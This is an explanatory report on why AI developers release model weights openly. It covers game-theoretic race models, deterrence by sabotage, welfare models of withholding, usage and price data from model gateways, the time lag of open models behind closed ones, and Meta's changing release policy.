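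*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), questions two of the assumptions. In the original model, a team with the slightest advantage always wins. If luck also affects who wins, a team gains less by cutting corners on safety, and public knowledge of capabilities often becomes safer than private knowledge, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less hard. The original model also lets only the winner cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues find that the risk rises as the losers' safety matters more, because the losers tend to be weaker teams that have cut more corners, and because each team relies on the others to be careful. A model in which losers can also cause a disaster is closer to the situation with open-weight models, since people can do harm with the second-best model as well as the best.

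### Whether more competitors mean more danger

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of players. Its historical example is the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, including the war's winners. In Polborn's model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, but if any player passes an unknown threshold, the technology destroys everyone. The risk depends only on the least careful player, so nobody gains by being more careful than that player, and all of them end up equally reckless.

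Suppose the player most eager to win values winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to the loosening. If stronger technology gives a moderate advantage, the probability of catastrophe in the best equilibrium (a situation in which no player wants to change its choice) is 6.7% with two players, just under 5% with five, and about 3% with ten. If a small lead is nearly decisive, the probability with two players is 42%.

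More players reduce the risk because each player is less likely to win by slightly loosening its safety standards, while a catastrophe would be just as bad for the player that caused it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a team's lack of safety hurts it only if it wins, so a team with many competitors has less reason to worry about safety.

Polborn's result depends on three conditions. The players have to settle on the best equilibrium, because complete recklessness by everybody is always an equilibrium too. The result is guaranteed only if the keenest player values winning no more than survival. It also assumes that adding players doesn't change how eager the keenest one is. If the three additional players include one that values winning five times as much, the risk with five players is about 18% instead of just under 5%. Spreading a model to more developers could therefore make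 a race safer, or much more dangerous if even one newcomer is far keener to win.

Both models assume that a disaster hurts those who cause it. This assumption fits an exploding atmosphere better than it fits extortion or fraud committed with a developer's AI model. For most induced harm, b is well below 100%, so developers have less reason for restraint than either theoretical model implies.

Experimenters have also let people play such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired each participant with an anonymous competitor and asked both to play companies that could develop their technology safely or unsafely, for ten rounds on average. Its main finding was that falling behind drove players to develop unsafely.

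Whoever had made the most progress by the end won. In a closely related game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses everything it has earned, including the prize. If people who are behind take risks even when they may lose everything themselves, followers whose risks fall on strangers are unlikely to be more careful. The players were not executives, though, and had much less at stake.

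Choi and colleagues study when two competing firms deploy their systems if the first to deploy gets a larger share of the market. Each firm can deploy now, or test its system first and deploy later. When the chance of an unsafe system is fairly low, both may deploy too early, partly because they fear missing out. At a higher risk, each would rather let the other go first and learn from what happens. At a still higher risk, both wait. So competition does the most damage when developers think their models are probably safe.

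### Openness as a move in the race

None of these models lets a player publish its work. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, add that choice, and believe they are the first to do so in a model of the AI race. A player that opens its model makes progress through outside contributions and a better reputation, which helps with recruitment. Its rivals also make progress, because they can study and build on the model. Each player cares about the difference between its own position and that of its best rival. It therefore opens its model if

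**its own gain > the rise in its best rival's position**

Suppose the leader is at 100, a challenger at 90 and a follower at 60. If the follower publishes, it gains 5, the leader gains 2 and the challenger gains 8. The follower is then 37 behind its best rival, the leader, instead of 40. The challenger's larger gain doesn't affect this gap, because the challenger is still behind the leader. If the leader publishes instead, and gains 5 while the challenger gains 15, both are at 105 and the leader has lost its lead of 10.

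Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that players far behind have the most reason to open their models. This fits the releases by followers, and explains them without assuming complements or a wish to harm the leader. But the conclusion depends on their assumption that a weak player's release helps the leaders little. They also count narrowing the gap from 40 to 37 as a gain, although a follower that expects the winner to take everything might not care about the difference. Their model leaves out harm. Including it would give the follower a loss of b × H to weigh against its progress, but wouldn't change the follower's choice if b were close to zero.

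A release also affects how hard others race. *how do open ai models affect incentive to race* (2024), a post by the user jessicata on LessWrong, a forum much used by people who work on AI safety, argues that open models weaken the profit motive. The post assumes that customers pay for a closed model only what it is worth to them beyond the best free one. If the free model is worth 40 a day to a customer and the closed one 70, the company can charge 30. If an upgrade made the closed model worth 100, the company could charge 60, which is 30 more than before.

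If the free model improves to 55, the company earns less, but the upgrade still adds 30 to its earnings. If the free model improves to 80, it overtakes the current closed model. The company then earns nothing without the upgrade and 20 with it, so the upgrade adds 20 instead of 30. On these assumptions, a better open model either reduces the incentive to race or leaves it unchanged.

Several commenters dispute the post's assumptions. One imagines a company that would rather not advance the frontier and doesn't need to while its current model makes money. If a free model catches up, the company must build a stronger one or go bankrupt. Another commenter points out that founders tend to believe they will succeed, so poor prospects may not slow them down for a long time. The post also considers only one closed developer and leaves out how open models help anyone training a new model.

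The replies are more persuasive about states. A government that thinks it is hopelessly behind may spend its money on something else, but if an open model brings its researchers close to the frontier, it may decide to compete after all. It worries much less than a company about whether the result will be profitable. But open releases can also weaken the incentive to race. *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if rivals can steal the winner's weights, winning is worth less and losing is less frightening, so better security would make states race harder. By the same logic, states that expect strong models to become public within months have less reason to race for a short lead. An open release can draw more states into a race while making it less valuable to win, and theory alone does not determine which effect is larger.

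In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) was mainly concerned that openness could leave the leading developer less room for caution. By openness he meant promptly publishing source code and research, which was common among leading companies at the time. He considered the short-term effects mostly good, since free software reaches more people. In the longer term, he thought openness about code and science could bring competitors closer together. A developer with a long lead can use some of it for safety measures that take time or reduce performance, but one that is only a few weeks ahead may lose the race if it does the same. Bostrom saw less danger in openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals.

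Bostrom also distinguished between a rule that makes everyone more open and one developer's decision to be more open. A general rule could reduce investment in research, because no one could charge much for new ideas. One developer's decision does not have that effect on everyone, so it is more likely to speed up progress, though he cited an economic model in which even a single charitable release drives out more research than it adds. If a release does speed up progress, every company has less time for safety work.

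All of this assumes that winning benefits the winner. AI Impacts, a research project, has published an argument that AI may not be an arms race, because going fast may be bad even for whoever does it. People may act as if they were in a race because they wrongly believe they would gain from winning, and that belief would still affect what they release.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears the leader's model may consider stopping it by force. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang built a theory on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In their theory, a state sees a rival close to building AI far more capable than people. The rival may dominate every other country if it succeeds, and everyone may suffer if it loses control of the system, so the state has reason to disable the project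 before it is finished.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that rivals will threaten to sabotage the AI projects of any state that tries to get far ahead, and that this threat will discourage states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other. The sabotage could range from covert interference to open attacks on data centres. To keep a crisis from escalating, they want states to agree on what would provoke a response and to build large data centres away from cities.

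Critics of the comparison with nuclear deterrence include Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. A nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, which everyone would notice. But a state has to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is finished, so it needs to know how far the project has got. Much of the progress may come from better algorithms, which are hard to observe from outside. The state therefore risks attacking an ordinary company if it acts too early, or failing to stop the project if it acts too late. Abecassis argues that states would therefore have to set the threshold for sabotage earlier than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose.

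Sabotage could also start a war, or encourage the target to continue in secret. A supporter of the theory can answer that deterrence does not require certainty, because a government might not spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that others could ruin. This answer is stronger for projects that need a few enormous data centres than for research that can be done in many smaller ones.

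Open release undermines this kind of deterrence because a state can threaten a training run in a known place but cannot disable weights that thousands of people have copied. For a state that is behind, encouraging open release is less dangerous than sabotage as a way to keep a rival from having a capability to itself. But nobody can withdraw the capability afterwards from anyone, including terrorists, which is why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to guard the weights of the most dangerous systems.

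### Who loses time when a model stays closed

People who defend withholding a model usually say that it gains time, but Commey asks who is being delayed. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent. The maintainers of a small software project probably can't. Both groups will eventually get another model good enough for the same task, but the attackers may get it first.

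Commey gives each group a constant rate at which its members find substitutes. The average wait is 1 divided by the rate. In the baseline case, sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders 0.70, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Withholding the model gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders, after discounting later years, exactly when

**adversaries' rate > defenders' rate**

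After one year at the baseline rates, about 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders have a substitute for the model. Releasing the model at the start would have given it to the remaining 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders, so the release adds more to the defenders if both groups find the model equally useful. If defenders instead get substitutes faster than adversaries, the release adds more to the adversaries. With a rate of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, it adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' capability as to the defenders' after a year. A release can also add more to the adversaries if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

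A third group, opportunistic attackers, will not steal or distill a model but will use a free one. Without a release, they acquire the capability at a rate close to zero, so a release gives them almost all of it at once. A faster rate for sophisticated adversaries therefore does not show that a release is desirable. Commey compares four policies by their effect on welfare, which is the benefit from using the model minus the harm, with a further deduction because nobody can recall published weights.

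| Policy | Who gets the model | Welfare at baseline | Share of 2,048 cases in which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders, then everybody | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | Everybody at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | Users of a hosted or restricted service | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Everybody at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

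Only the differences between the welfare figures matter, and the first two policies score nearly the same. The best window at baseline lasts 1.72 years, but Commey advises against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year limit he set. A window helps only if the selected defenders install their protection before the adversaries find a substitute. At the baseline rates, they have about a 72% chance of doing so. If defenders are five times slower and adversaries about four times faster, they have only an 11% chance with a one-year window.

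In Commey's baseline case, safeguards improve an open release even though sophisticated users can remove them. Commey assumes they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. If there were hardly any opportunistic misuse to deter, minimal restrictions would be better.

Every value in the model is illustrative, including the two rates. To see how much the values matter, Commey varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations, which produced the shares in the table. Those shares are not probabilities, and they depend on how wide a range he allowed for each input. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and in 32.3% with wide ones, close to the 33.4% for safeguarded open weights. With the middle set of ranges, controlled access is best in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse is in its lowest quarter and in 38.2% when it is in its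 highest. The assumed benefits of access matter at least as much as how fast adversaries find substitutes. The three policies that end in a public release keep the same order of benefits in every combination, so the exercise does not test that order.

Measurements could narrow these ranges, but the available ones do not fit Commey's model closely. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tasks. That suggests shorter waits than Commey's baseline, at least for people who can run the open-weight models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3. A state agency may have that many, but a small hospital does not. No one has measured how long either would need to turn a published model into a working attack or defence.

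The calculation describes what would be best for society, but no developer has to follow it. A leader may withhold a model whose release would benefit society, because controlled access protects its revenue even when it gives defenders no useful time. A follower that sells computing may publish a model that leaves society worse off. Commey attributes both errors to the same private objective, in which the developer counts all of its own profit but only its own share of the harm.

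## Data on which models are released openly and what happens to leaders' business

If developers care only about profit, those well ahead of their rivals should mostly keep their models closed, and those with other products to sell should release theirs openly more often. Economists have looked for both patterns in data on models. It is harder to tell whether open releases have taken business from the leaders, because the leaders' sales have grown over the same period.

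### Who opens a model

Habibi compared the scores of 86 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with the score of the best open model. Models that led by ten points were about 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released openly. Models from large technology companies were about 21 percentage points more likely to be open. If the two effects can be added, a large company with a 20-point lead was about as likely to release its model openly as a start-up with no lead.

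This fits the theory, but it reflects fewer than 86 separate decisions, because a developer tends to choose one policy for a whole family of models. Habibi counts only Google, Meta and Microsoft as large technology companies, so Meta's policy of publishing its Llama models may account for much of the 21 points. The study dates from January 2025, before the strong Chinese releases of 2026 and Amazon's publication of Ergo.

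Habibi also found that research activity increased after Meta released LLaMA in early 2023, but warns that this doesn't prove the release caused the increase. OpenAI launched GPT-4 within weeks of the LLaMA leak, and interest in language models was growing everywhere.

Habibi used these findings to build a theory in which a model's owner weighs outside improvements, which it can use in its own products, against lost fees. The owner opens the model once the value of those improvements passes a threshold set by the lost fees. The theory predicts that the incentive to open rises and then falls as the owner's share of all the products that could use the model grows. This is because an owner with few such products has little to improve, while an owner with nearly all of them has few outsiders to learn from.

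Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the owner has a share s of the products, outside improvements are worth 400 × s × (1 − s) to it, and it gives up 100 × (1 − s) in fees by opening the model. With a 10% share, the owner would gain 36 and give up 90, so it keeps the model closed. With a 50% share, it would gain 100 and give up 50, so opening pays. With a 95% share, it would gain 19 and give up 5, so opening still pays, but only slightly.

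The prediction fits Meta, which has many products of its own, and Anthropic, which has few. It fits DeepSeek and Moonshot less well, which also have few products but publish their best models. Their fees may have been low enough to give up.

### How openness affects adoption

Jamison and Yu studied developers that already publish weights and asked why they open some models more fully than others. Their sample covered 95 models from five owners (Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba) between July 2023 and October 2025. Each model counted once for every month with complete data, which gave 475 model-months. They measured adoption as the number of developers who built on a model that month, according to Hugging Face. The median was 8 and the maximum was 534.

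Jamison and Yu scored openness by hand from the developers' documentation. They gave each model 0, 0.5 or 1 under six headings (weights, licence, training data, architecture, ease of retraining and ease of running) and took the average. For quality, q, they used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then estimated how adoption changes as openness increases:

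**effect of openness on adoption = 6.453 − 14.923 × q**

Adoption in this formula is the logarithm of the model's share of developers relative to the share who chose something outside the sample. The effect is positive for weaker models and negative above a quality of about 0.43. If an owner raises a model's score under one heading by half a point, for example by relaxing the licence, the model's share relative to the outside group rises by about 39% for a model of median quality (0.169) but falls by about 16% for the best model in the sample (0.575).

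Jamison and Yu suggest that the freedom to modify a strong model is worth less because it usually needs rented servers, while developers can run and adapt a small model on their own machines. They did not test this explanation. The scoring may produce part of the pattern, because a large model can lose points for openness just for needing extreme hardware or being too large to retrain on ordinary research machines. All 95 models get full marks for their weights, so the formula cannot be used to predict what would happen if an owner withheld them.

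The owner of an open model may benefit immediately, by selling related services to adopters, and later, by learning from their work when it trains its next model. Across 62 pairs of successive models, each additional hundred developers building on the older model was associated with a quality score about 0.05 higher for the newer one. Jamison and Yu calculated how much each benefit would have to be worth for the owners' choices to make sense, which led to their estimate that immediate benefits cover less than half of immediate costs. Only Alibaba had a clearly positive immediate benefit. The estimates for DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

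Jamison and Yu inferred the costs in this calculation rather than observing them. They assumed that an adopter is worth 2.5 units to the owner now and chose the cost of openness that best explained the owners' decisions. Holding that cost fixed, they then estimated the adopter's value as 0.03, about an eightieth of what they had assumed. Repeating the procedure until the two values agreed was numerically unstable. When they assumed 1 or 5 instead, the estimated immediate value was again far below the assumption, but the main cost parameter ranged from 0.0016 to 211. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the figure of "less than half".

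The estimate of future gains is also hard to interpret. In the data it is very closely correlated with the immediate benefit, as Jamison and Yu acknowledge in an appendix, and it may reflect motives that the model leaves out. If Meta released Llama partly to weaken OpenAI, or DeepSeek published a model partly to please its government, the calculation would probably count that motive as a belief in future gains.

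The sampled models have only five owners, so one company's habits can shift the results considerably. Scoring errors can also affect the results. Llama-3.2-3B gets full marks for its licence, although the scoring rules give Meta's custom licences only half a mark. The sample contains no closed models, so it cannot show why a developer closes one, or how an open release affects a closed competitor.

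### What usage figures count

Published estimates of how much people use open models differ widely. Many come from OpenRouter, a private company that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenRouter can choose a model's host by price or speed and can fall back to another model. OpenRouter ranks models by tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

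Open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. They passed half by mid-2026, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), which summarises Mozilla's data. In June, the five most used models were all open-weight. DeepSeek's V4 Flash led with 18.4 trillion tokens, about twice as many as the most used closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

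These figures leave out the developers' own services, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, as Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026) points out. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they probably care more about price than most customers do. They don't resemble a typical business either. In the *Demand for LLMs* data, the public app with the most usage was Chub AI, a site for role-playing with chatbots.

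OpenRouter is also small, and a large part of the business, open and closed, never passes through it. It processed about 25 trillion tokens a week in 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion a day. That is about eleven times as much as OpenRouter, and twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

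Open models' ranking also depends on whether usage is counted in tokens or requests, since an AI agent that rereads a long file at every step can use millions of tokens on one job. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that in June open models led OpenRouter in tokens but not in requests. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google to become the first open model to lead in requests.

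Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs a similar gateway to many models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that open-weight models had 29% of the gateway's tokens in June 2026. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports 56% in August. Because the share nearly doubled in two months, it may depend on a few large customers.

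*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analyses 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Hugging Face does not host closed models, so its download data can compare Alibaba with Meta but not with OpenAI. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama models had 476 million. One download might be a student's experiment or the start of a service with a million users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* also describes a growing group of intermediaries who compress or adapt other developers' models and post the results, so the download count on the original model's page can understate how far the model has spread.

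| Source | What it counts | Period | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Tokens | Late 2025 | About a third |
| OpenRouter | Tokens | Mid-2026 | More than half |
| Vercel | Tokens | June 2026 | 29% |
| Vercel | Tokens | August 2026 | 56% |
| Vercel | Customers' spending | June 2026 | Under 4% |
| Mozilla's survey | Developers who use any open model | 2026 | 79% |

In Mozilla's survey, 71% of developers used closed models and half used both open and closed models. A rise in the use of open models therefore does not necessarily mean that developers have stopped using closed ones.

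### Spending and prices

Open models account for a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. On Vercel in June, Anthropic had 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending, while all open-weight models together had 29% of the tokens and less than 4% of the spending. Customers paid Anthropic at least about fourteen times as much per token. Mozilla similarly put open models at about a third of usage and 4% of revenue across the market in July, though its estimate may not be independent of Vercel's.

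Spending shares would look much the same whether open models took only cheap work or also took expensive work from the leaders, so they don't show that the leaders' business is unaffected. Suppose a customer moves a job from a closed model that charges $14 to an open one that costs $1. The closed developer loses $14, but spending on open models rises by only $1. The customer keeps the other $13, which no longer appears in the figures.

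*State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, argues that closed models get the valuable tasks and open ones the high-volume, cheaper tasks. It finds that usage hardly depends on price, since a model that costs 10% less has only about 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. However, this compares different models rather than following one model through a price change. Good models cost more and attract more users, which hides the effect of price. Customers who paid extra for Claude when cheaper models were clearly worse might not do so once a cheap model is good enough.

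The price of running a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from around $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in three years. Mozilla's September edition puts the fall at about sixtyfold over 45 months. By either estimate, the price halved every six to eight months. According to Business Standard, Mozilla attributes much of the fall to open models, because Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek pushed prices down within a few months in 2024 and the rest of the market had to respond. That is plausible, but better chips, more efficient models and competition among closed developers also lowered prices, and the figures do not separate these causes.

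Leaders can avoid much of this fall by selling newer models. In August 2026, the best open model scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 30% as much. It scored three points below the top closed model and cost 60% as much. These are list prices, and large customers may pay less. Still, Anthropic could ask more than three times as much for a model with a small lead on the index, which suggests that customers were paying for more than the score.

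The average price can also fall because customers switch to cheaper models, even if no one cuts prices. Kitson reports that Vercel's average price per token fell by 23.2% in August. At June's spending per token, the rise in open models' share from 29% to 56% would alone have lowered the average by about a third. Open developers can raise prices too. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level, the first such increase Mozilla recorded. A shortage of servers may explain the increase better than an attempt to recover earlier losses, because customers could still move to other hosts.

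### Revenue growth and the missing comparison

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, an average annual pace of about $33 billion. By August its annual pace was above $65 billion, according to Cloutier and colleagues, or roughly twice the first-half average. OpenAI's revenue also grew strongly. This growth came in the same months that open models were gaining share on both OpenRouter and Vercel, so the simplest version of the undercutting claim, that free models were already shrinking the leaders' sales, is wrong.

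The more serious claim is that the leaders would have earned more without open models. Testing it requires an estimate of what they would have earned if nobody had released any. Suppose a leader's revenue rises from 20 to 60. If it would otherwise have reached 75, open models cost the leader 15. If it would have reached only 55, they added 5, perhaps because companies tried AI cheaply and then paid for something better. The leader's accounts show 60 in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which happened. Falling revenue would not prove the claim either, since a leader can also lose customers to another closed developer.

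*Demand for LLMs* distinguishes substitution, where a new model takes usage from existing ones, from market expansion, where it brings new usage. A release can cause both. For example, a company might replace Claude with Kimi for routine coding and spend part of the savings on Claude for harder problems.

Revenue also doesn't measure profit. A leader that cuts prices to keep its customers may process so many more tokens that its revenue rises even though it earns less on each one. Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread worry that models will become interchangeable, which they think would be disastrous for the leading developers' profit margins.

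Much of the revenue growth came before open models were good enough to take the work. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. By contrast, they say GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought in much of Anthropic's revenue. K3's weights have been out only since late July, so a revenue figure from August can reflect very little of its effect, because large customers take time to test a model and some are still under contract.

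Stories about individual companies are suggestive at best. @IT recounts three from Mozilla's report:

- A division of Microsoft used up its annual AI budget within months and cancelled most of its licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.
- Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month for each tool.
- Stripe, a payments company, runs open models on its own machines and cut the cost of running them by 73%.

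The Microsoft and Uber cases show that large customers react to high bills, but not that they moved the work to open models. Stripe's saving included a two-thirds cut in the number of graphics processors it needed, which suggests that it was already running models itself and found better software to run them. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI may not have lost any business as a result.

Large companies, which have the most to spend, still lean towards closed models. In Mozilla's survey, 73% of large enterprises that used closed models had put them into production, against 57% for open models. Among small companies, the rates were almost the same. Mozilla blames poor tools and lack of trust more than the models' ability. But in @IT's account, inadequate performance was the complaint that most separated developers who had abandoned open models from those who stayed, which is some reason to doubt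 Mozilla's explanation. If the main obstacle is tools, other companies can remove it without training a better model, and the leaders may not keep this advantage.

Better evidence would come from comparing tasks where open models match closed ones with tasks where they lag. Open models are about level with closed ones at building websites but well behind at finding information in very long documents. If they take business from the leaders, closed developers should lose more sales, or cut their prices more, for website building. An interruption in the supply of a closed model would also be useful. On 12 June 2026, an American export order forced Anthropic to stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Usage records from before, during and after the stoppage could show how many customers turned to an open model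 and how many stayed with it, though some may have switched for reliability rather than price.

### How far open models trail

How much a leader can charge depends partly on how soon an open model matches its own. Researchers usually measure this lag by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. Raschka did this with a version of Artificial Analysis's tests designed for comparisons over time.

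| Model | Weights published | Days behind at that time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag is shortest on the day of a release and then grows until somebody publishes a better open model. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days, and by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. Without a stronger open release, it will reach six months at the start of March 2027. Customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service twelve days before they could download it, so for them the lag was 52 days at first. But the leaders may have had equally good models in private for some time before selling them, which would make the lag longer.

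Other measures show a somewhat longer typical lag between closed and open models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates an average of about four months on its own capabilities index. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months using data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. By Mozilla's estimate, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. If the best closed model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person twelve hours, the best open model succeeds half the time at tasks that take about seven.

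Mozilla also finds that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Such extrapolations have a poor record. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend in the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on that date. Raschka measured the lag on the same day, using a different index, and got three months. Dborin had not taken the forecast very seriously, because the average lag across 18 tests was just under five months and had barely changed over the whole period.

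Averages hide large differences between tasks. In Mozilla's September edition, Kimi K3 ranked first in blind comparisons of website code. In a test of professional work scored like a chess rating, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points, which means judges would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%. A law firm with long case files may therefore face a much wider gap than a web designer.

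In November 2026, some reports claimed that the gap was widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. It cited new American limits on renting chips in other Asian countries, a reported delay in Z.ai's releases, and stronger defences against distillation. The nine-month figure is a projection of what might happen if these obstacles slow Chinese developers further. The article also cites a current gap of six to seven months, but that figure appears to come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and applies only to cybersecurity.

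The article also cites Artificial Analysis's main index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and K3.1 Pro only 47. In Mozilla's table from 1 September, the best open model had been just three points behind. But Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, as Tom's Hardware acknowledges. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* explains that the company rebuilt the index so that developers could not train on most of the questions. If open developers had trained on material close to the old questions, the new tests may have revealed a gap that already existed.

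PYMNTS reported that the gap had narrowed the week Moonshot and Mistral published their new weights. It relied partly on a financial research test in which K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is narrow evidence for a claim about models in general. K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag at release of the five models on Raschka's fixed scale. This makes it unlikely that the gap had widened overall by early November, though it could have started widening afterwards.

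On Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, closed models' lead over open models shrank from about 8% in January 2024 to almost nothing when DeepSeek released R1 a year later. By March 2026 the lead had grown back to 3.3%, after closed developers released stronger reasoning models. Copying may help keep the gap small, in which case better defences against copying could widen it. Chip shortages could also widen it, but their effect might not appear in test scores until the models now in training are released.

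A lag of three to five months still leaves a leader time to sell each new model before a free one matches it. Anthropic sold Fable 5.1 for 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and was selling Fable 5.2 within another month.

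## What developers have said about their motives and what they have done

Sales figures and test scores cannot show why a company published a model. Executives have often given reasons, but chose them knowing that customers, recruits and regulators would be listening. Hardly any founders have said in interviews that they hoped to drive down OpenAI's prices, but this is weak evidence about whether they did, because it would be unwise to admit it.

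It is easier to judge a company's motives from its conduct when its position changes. Suppose a company that is behind publishes its models and says it believes in openness. If it later takes the lead, it will probably keep publishing if it was sincere and stop if it was being opportunistic. A statement that goes against a company's commercial interest also deserves more weight than one that serves it. Neither test is conclusive, because a stronger model may also be more dangerous, and even a sincere company would then have a reason to keep it closed.

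### Meta's two reversals

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the release of Llama 3.1 in July 2024 in an open letter, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. He argued that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models was not its business. In terms of the simple test, he was saying that Meta's R was close to zero. He also wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", as quoted in Fortune (2025).

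According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024), doubters thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a free model. The release fits both explanations, since a latecomer gives up little revenue from paid access by releasing its model for free.

In 2025, Meta formed an expensive new team, Meta Superintelligence Labs, to catch up with the leaders. It also became more cautious about releasing its models openly. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that Meta delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and suggested it might keep future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls. Meta cited "novel safety concerns". In April 2026, it launched Muse Spark as a closed model.

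Four months later, on 10 August, Meta changed course again and published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a PC with a single graphics card. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune (2026) described as Meta's most advanced model on the market. It kept that promise on 15 October by releasing an 816-billion-parameter version with extra safety training, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

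By then Meta had stronger models. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta offers its strongest, called Muse Wonder, only through its own services. In Meta's results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on one coding test, below Kimi K3's 85, but did better on a test of choosing and using software tools. Anyone who wanted a free coding model could already download a better one, so Meta probably gave up few sales by publishing its own.

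Zuckerberg's 2024 reasoning no longer applies to Meta's best models, because Meta now plans to charge for some of its AI. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published with Muse Glimmer, he promised free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing. He also wrote that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", because people want the most advanced model. He was arguing against rules that would delay American releases, but the same reasoning supports keeping the best weights private.

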